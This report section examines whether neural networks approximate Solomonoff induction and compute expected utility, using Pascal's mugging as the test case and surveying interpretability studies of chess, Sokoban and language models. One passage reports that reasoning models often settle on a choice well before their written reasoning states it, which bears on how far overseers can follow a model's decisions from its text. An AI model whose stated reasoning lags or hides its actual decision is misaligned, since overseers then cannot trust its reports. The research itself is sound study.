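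Larger networks did better in these experiments. Large transformers trained on the random programs transferred what they had learned to other tasks. The best possible predictor is known for a simpler class of sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones. Large transformers and large LSTMs, an older kind of network with a memory, matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols.

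This is good evidence that networks can learn to average over many explanations, but only over those that are common in the training data. A particular 67-bit program comes up about once in 1.5 × 10^20 random draws, so no training run will contain it unless someone puts it there. The ideal mixture gives that program a small, definite weight, but training gives the network no information about what the weight should be.

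*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) proposes three broader hypotheses. The first is that transformers can be modelled as approximations of Solomonoff induction, and the second is that they approximate it better than other sequence predictors do. The third is that the training process also approximates it, if we treat the whole training corpus as the sequence given to Solomonoff's predictor. The first hypothesis is hard to refute without a standard for how good the approximation must be.

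Later work is more cautious. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff's method averages over programs while a transformer applies a finite set of learned transformations. Solomonoff's guarantee that predictions converge to the true probabilities does not automatically carry over to transformers. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger 2018 result by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg also argues that a prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, so in this sense no prior is universal. A network's assumptions come from its architecture and its data.

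### Log loss says little about the tail

All these results concern how networks treat reasonably probable hypotheses. A mugging depends on the tail of the prior, where the probabilities are 10^-20 or less, and a predictor can be excellent on average even if the probabilities in its tail are almost arbitrary.

Consider a possible next symbol that never occurs in training. If a model gives it probability ε, the symbols that do occur get less probability, which adds −ln(1 − ε), or about ε, nats to the loss on each prediction (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing ε = 10^-12 rather than 10^-30 therefore adds about 10^-12 nats per prediction, or about 10 nats over ten trillion predictions. A typical model's total loss over that much text would be trillions of nats. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − 10^-12 rounds to 1, so the computed loss may not change at all.

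This difference can determine whether an expected-utility maximizer pays a mugger. If the mugger demands five dollars and threatens 10^25 lives, an agent with a credence of 10^-12 in the threat expects refusing to lose 10^13 lives, so it pays. With a credence of 10^-30, the expected loss is a hundred-thousandth of a life, less than the thousandth that five dollars would save elsewhere, so it refuses.

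The mechanics of training also imply that the data barely constrain a language model's smallest probabilities. The model's final layer gives each possible symbol a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When a symbol fails to appear, the update lowers its score in proportion to its current probability p, so the updates shrink as p falls. If nothing else affects the score, each update adds roughly the step size to 1/p, so with a step size of 0.1, p would take 10^31 updates to reach 10^-30. In a real network the scores share weights, so training on other symbols can move p much further in either direction. The smallest probabilities then depend on how the network generalizes.

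Perfect training on a finite set of sequences would not make a network's implicit prior resemble the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that the log loss on such a set is lowest when the model reproduces the sequences' frequencies exactly, which gives every other sequence a probability of zero. Real models give unseen sentences some probability because limits on their capacity and training keep them from memorizing everything, and because their architecture spreads probability to similar text.

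Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how loose the constraint is. They compare a learned predictor with the ideal Bayesian mixture, and suppose that the learned predictor's expected total loss is at most η bits worse. For a source to which the mixture gives prior weight w, they show that the learned predictor's total squared error S satisfies

S ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

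The first term is the usual loss from having to recognize an unlikely source, and the second is the loss added by approximation. With η at 0.01 bits and w at 10^-20, the first term is 66 bits and the second is 10^18 bits. For the universal prior, the second term grows as η × 2^K, where K is the complexity of the source. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many sources.

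The proof constructs a bad predictor from an opening sequence that has a tiny probability q under the mixture but is certain under one particular source. Only after that opening, the predictor replaces its next N predictions of binary symbols with coin flips. Each coin flip adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs with probability q, so the expected total loss rises by at most qN bits. If q is 10^-20, then 10^18 coin flips add at most a hundredth of a bit. A predictor could therefore score almost perfectly and still respond at random to an opening as rare as the speech of a mugger who claims to come from another world.

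This result describes the worst predictor that the loss allows, and a real network may do much better. The extra error is only of order η when averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights. Li and Teng offer this as an explanation of why models do well on broad benchmarks and badly in rare situations. If the mix of situations changes after training, but none becomes more than C times as common, the error is of order log C + Cη. People like to test chatbots with Pascal's mugging, so suppose a conversation with a weight of 10^-20 in training makes up one in a thousand conversations afterwards. C is then 10^17, and the bound is again too large to be useful. Adding such conversations to the training data would fix this, and Li and Teng regard their theorem as a reason for developers to add synthetic examples of rare but important tasks.

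### The probability of a sentence and the credence in its claim

Even if a language model assigned accurate probabilities to very unlikely text, they would be probabilities that the text occurs. Bostrom's Pascal needs a credence that the mugger is telling the truth, which can be enormously different.

The phrase "3^^^^3 people" has 13 characters, while "7,625,597,484,987 people" has 24 and refers to a vastly smaller number. Someone who has read discussions of Pascal's mugging will expect the first phrase after "simulate and kill". A good language model should also give it a high probability there, although almost nobody who writes the phrase believes that anyone can carry out the threat.

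Sentences also routinely have tiny probabilities. If each of 20 words in a sentence has a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the whole sentence has a probability of 10^-20, the credence that our example agent gave to the mugger. Most sentences in this report are less probable than that. A language model computes such probabilities constantly during training, but they measure how surprising the wording is, so an obviously true sentence can be less probable than a well-known false one.

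In a fantasy novel, a stranger who claims magic powers is usually telling the truth, so a language model continuing the novel should assign a high probability to the sky splitting open. If it is continuing a police report, it should assign a high probability to an arrest. Both predictions may be excellent, but neither is the model's estimate of the chance that a real stranger has magic powers. The log loss would reward such an estimate only to the extent that it helped predict later text.

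Mistaking a language model's next-word probabilities for its credences could do practical damage. An expected-utility program built around the model could ask it whether a mugger can carry out his threat, then use the probability that the next word is "yes" as its credence. Some people answer such questions in jest or in character, so the model might reasonably give "yes" a probability of one in 10,000. The program would then calculate that a threat to 10^30 lives carries an expected loss of 10^26 lives, and pay the mugger. A model that wrote out its credence would avoid this mistake, but researchers have compared models' stated probabilities with their choices only at ordinary odds.

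Vulnerability to the mugging depends on how quickly credence falls as the stakes rise. Writing 10^300 instead of 10^30 takes one more character and probably makes the text only a little less likely. A model whose credence fell no faster than that would have the heavy-tailed prior that the mugging requires. But a model may instead have learned from warnings about fraud to lower its credence at least as fast as the promise grows. None of the studies of implicit priors tests this. An experimenter could keep the mugger's story fixed, raise the number of lives from ten to 10^30, and plot the model's credence against that number on logarithmic scales. If the slope were −1 or steeper, naming a larger number would not raise the expected value of paying the mugger.

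### Limits on computation and precision

Solomonoff's prior includes programs that run for any length of time. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol it produces, so it cannot compute the predictions of a program that needs 10^30 steps. The limit of s steps in Grau-Moya and colleagues' training data excludes such programs.

This would protect an agent that had to simulate a hypothesis to take it seriously, since nobody can simulate 3^^^^3 people. But a language model can represent the claim that a vast number of people will die without simulating them, and can reason about it as easily as about a claim involving ten people. Reasoning models can also use more computation by writing more steps, though still far less than the simulation would need.

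Limited precision doesn't force small credences to zero. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10^-8, so a network that stored 10^-20 directly would round it to 0. But networks usually work with scores that act as logarithms of probabilities, and the natural logarithm of 10^-20 is about −46. The 16-bit format can represent that logarithm to within 0.016, which keeps the probability accurate to within 2%.

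Rounding can even favour the mugger. The expected loss from the original threat is ten billion lives, and numbers of that size are 1,024 apart in the 32-bit floating-point format. If an agent added to that total the thousandth of a life that five dollars would save, rounding would remove it and leave the threat.

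## What inspection of networks and search procedures shows about expectation calculations

The experiments on choices and priors use only a network's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has a network's weights can also record its activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes an input. For the few networks that researchers have examined closely, these recordings give more direct evidence of whether they calculate expected utility.

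To find an explicit expectation calculation, a researcher would have to locate separate representations of the possible outcomes, their probabilities and their values, then show that the network combines them and acts on the result. The researcher can train a small model, called a probe, to read one of these quantities off the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The researcher can test whether it does with an intervention, which means changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

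Suppose a model chooses a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $5. If it calculates an expectation, changing its internal representation of the probability to 4%, or of the prize to $40, should make it take the $5, since either change makes the gamble worth $4. Changing them together to 4% and $250 should leave it gambling, because the gamble is still worth $10. A model that stores only a single rating of the gamble's attractiveness has no separate representations of probability and prize to change.

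### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest case of a trained network that represents future outcomes comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Because it handles each square much as a language model handles a word, the researchers could look for information stored in its representations of particular squares.

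The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning move, that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the activations of one square from the altered board into the network's processing of the original. Corrupting the square where the player's following move would land, two turns ahead, in one of the later layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Corrupting the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

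A probe could also predict the move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The network has 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes between squares. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single one of them to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. That weight connected the square of the later move to the square of the first.

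Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions. So the network represents outcomes, and these representations affect its choice of move. But chess involves no chance, and neither study found the network assigning probabilities to different futures or computing a sum weighted by them.

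A network can also perform a calculation that doesn't determine what it does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 97% of cases, a second output that predicts the result of the game gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so an agent that acted on its own valuations would have played the correct move in those cases.

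Most of the abandoned moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. When the researchers shifted its activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same shift gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the calculation. This preference makes sense in ordinary games, and positions like these most likely never came up in training. Similarly, a language model that had learned to be suspicious of strangers could refuse to pay a mugger even after calculating that it should, and one that had learned to comply with threats could just as well pay after calculating that it should refuse.

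### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Leela's network learned to imitate the results of a search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent that instead learned from reward alone. It played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can only be pushed, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game, and its network ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

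For every square, probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square or push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and its routes became more accurate.

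They then edited the agent's activations in specially made levels with a short route and a long one, so that it represented the long route as its plan. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Edits of the same size based on untrained probes worked in about 30% of attempts for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

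Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores future moves in particular groups of units, and the connections between these groups encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last steps, so another route can form.

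These results show that reward training can produce internal planning that nobody built in. But every push in Sokoban has only one possible result, so the agent has no probabilities to weigh, and the futures it represents are all arrangements of boxes in a grid. An agent can find a route through a known set of possibilities without being able to calculate expected utility across unlikely worlds.

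### Values and probabilities in language models

Language models can represent a much wider range of outcomes, and recent studies have found something like values and probabilities in their activations, though mostly separately.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, before it had written any of the answer. Fewer than 1% of the units in a layer, which they call value neurons, were enough for the prediction. In a Qwen model with seven billion weights, they set the top 1% of units to zero in one early layer at a time, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Doing the same to random units left accuracy at 74.6%. They also tested factual recall in one of these layers, and it hardly changed. They call this evidence preliminary, partly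 because the units they chose may overlap with units that have unusually large activations.

A correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the value in this study is just the chance of success. It can't exceed 1, and it contains no payoff separate from the probability.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found a process closer to reinforcement learning in Llama 3 70B. The model played a small game in which it chose left or right twice and learned the rewards by trial and error within the prompt. A feature in its activations tracked the error that Q-learning uses to correct its estimates, with a correlation of 0.58, and switching the feature off made the model play worse. If the model does run something like Q-learning on the outcomes in its prompt, then, like any Q-learner, it keeps no separate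 probability estimates that a mugger's claim could change.

Researchers have also found directions in a model's activations that influence what it prefers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a "preference vector" to the activations on one task's text and subtracting it from those on another's controls which task the model chooses. A random direction of the same size has no effect. In choices involving pain and pleasure, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found that a direction separating the two had only a modest effect on the model's choice. The preference vector comes close to a representation of value that drives choice, but the tasks the model chose between involved no probabilities.

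Other experiments provide evidence on probabilities. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models read sequences generated by a process whose hidden state they could only infer. Simple probes could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state, while probes trained on shuffled data could not. The models' predictions reflected these probabilities only imperfectly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly finds, in three models with public weights, that internal beliefs can be substantially more accurate than stated ones. These findings fit the theorem that generally competent agents must contain probabilities for the results of their actions. They also weaken the evidence from earlier experiments that treated a model's stated probability as its belief, since a model that writes "0%" to a mugger may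 still represent a small chance that he is telling the truth.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b walk through a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred the value of each position from the moves it made. They then calculated the expected value of each move under those beliefs. On average, the model's moves fell short of the best available one by 0.467 before it reasoned in writing and by 0.268 afterward.

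This is the closest thing to a direct test of expected-value choice in a language model, but it shows only whether the model acts as if it maximized expected value, because the researchers calculated the expected values themselves. The estimates were also rough. After the model reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing, and the probes identified the exact location only 13% of the time, down from 35% before reasoning. Part of the improvement may come from this uncertainty about location, which makes the expected values of the four moves more similar.

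None of these studies changed an internal probability while holding the payoff fixed, or the other way round, so the test with the $100 gamble has not been done.

### Tree search, where the average is outside the network

Some systems calculate an average in ordinary program code, where anyone can inspect it. The best-known are AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and engines built on the same design, such as the full version of Leela. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. The network's policy output gives a probability to each legal move, and its value output predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

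In its basic form, the search scores each move a in a position as

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried the move, P(a) is the probability that the policy gave it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The search then works as follows:

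1. Starting from the current position, it follows the highest-scoring move, for each player in turn, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position, which gives probabilities for the next moves and a predicted result.
3. The program adds the predicted result to the average of every move on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.
4. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move that it tried most often.

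The program trains by playing against itself. Its policy learns to match how often the search tried each move, and its value output learns to match the final results of the games.

The limits on the value output keep any single evaluation from dominating the average. If 99 simulations of a move return 0.2 and one returns 1, the average rises only from 0.2 to 0.208. If the value output could return 10^30, that one simulation would determine the choice of move. Since a narrow win counts as much as a large one, such programs are known for giving up pieces or territory to make a win more certain.

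The policy determines which possibilities enter the average. Suppose that c is 1, the best move has an average of 0.5, and an untried move starts with a Q of 0. The untried move then gets its first simulation only when P(a) × √N exceeds about 0.5. In a search of 10,000 simulations, a move to which the policy gives less than a 0.5% probability is never tried. A move with a probability of 10^-20 would need about 2.5 × 10^39 simulations. Actual programs use different constants and starting values, but they depend on the policy in the same way. Sandmann and colleagues observed this dependence in Leela. A full search solved the puzzles that the network alone got wrong, but it needed more simulations with the final layer's proposals than with those of the layer before.

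Turner and his critics disagree over whether AlphaZero optimizes reward, but its search has separate outcomes, values and averages, so it resembles an explicit expected-utility maximizer more than any network in this section does. One difference is that its averages are weighted by shares of simulations, not by probabilities of events. Most simulations go to moves that look good for the player choosing them. In a game with dice, the program could also sample the rolls, which would weight them by their probability, but a one-in-a-million roll would still be missing from about 99% of searches with 10,000 simulations.

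Like other game players, such a system gives a mugger no way to introduce new possibilities, and the most it can gain is a win. Both protections come from the game, so they would disappear if a language model proposed the possibilities and assigned them numerical values.

### Expected values in written reasoning

A reasoning model can by itself write down considerations, attach numbers to some of them and compare the results. Sandmann and colleagues mention the view that such models are policies that guide a search through possible chains of thought. Unlike a chess program, a reasoning model has no list of legal moves and no upper limit on the values it can assign, and a stranger can add a hypothesis by typing it into the prompt.

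Written reasoning is therefore the most direct way for a network of heuristics to fall for Pascal's mugging, because the network can learn to write out an expected-utility calculation without containing one. It might treat the threat to 10^30 lives like a textbook lottery, write down a credence of 10^-20, multiply the two and conclude that it should pay. In another attempt, the same model might write that strangers who make such claims are lying and never reach the multiplication. What the model writes first determines what enters the calculation, just as the moves a chess program's network proposes determine which positions its search evaluates.

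Prompting a model to do a calculation can change its choice, as it did when models bid on the St. Petersburg game. Huang and colleagues treat such prompts as interventions on behaviour, which don't show that the way the model decides has changed.

A network may also have already made its choice by other means when it writes out a calculation. Okcu and colleagues tested this in their grid by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a move. The probability of the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In half of the decisions, the preferred move stopped changing before the midpoint. Where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words), so someone reading the reasoning would often learn of the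 decision late. Okcu and colleagues note that other studies from 2026 also found reasoning models settling on answers well before they stop writing.

However, the reasoning text did influence the choice. The researchers attached the reasoning from one decision to the prompt from another, in which the model had made a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the attached reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made for that prompt.

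When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time if its first choice had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. Editing the activations directly had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did.

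These findings are compatible, because a model can form a preference from what it has written so far before it writes that preference down. They suggest that a written expected-value calculation may influence what a model does, at least while the model is undecided. But the experiments used one model of modest size and a choice between four moves. The researchers also measured the choice right after the inserted sentence, so a model that could keep reasoning might have corrected itself. The sentence also gave no reasoning, and the model may have followed it as it would an instruction rather than as a step in a calculation.

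A similar experiment could test a model that has written out the calculation above and is about to pay the mugger. A researcher could change the probability in its text from 10^-20 to 10^-40, correct the product to match, and let the model continue. The expected loss from refusing would then be 10^-10 of a life, so refusing would be better. If the model switches to refusing, and also responds correctly to changes in the number of lives, its written calculation meets the standard for an explicit expectation, with the probabilities and values in the text instead of the activations. If it still pays, its choice depends on something other than the written calculation.
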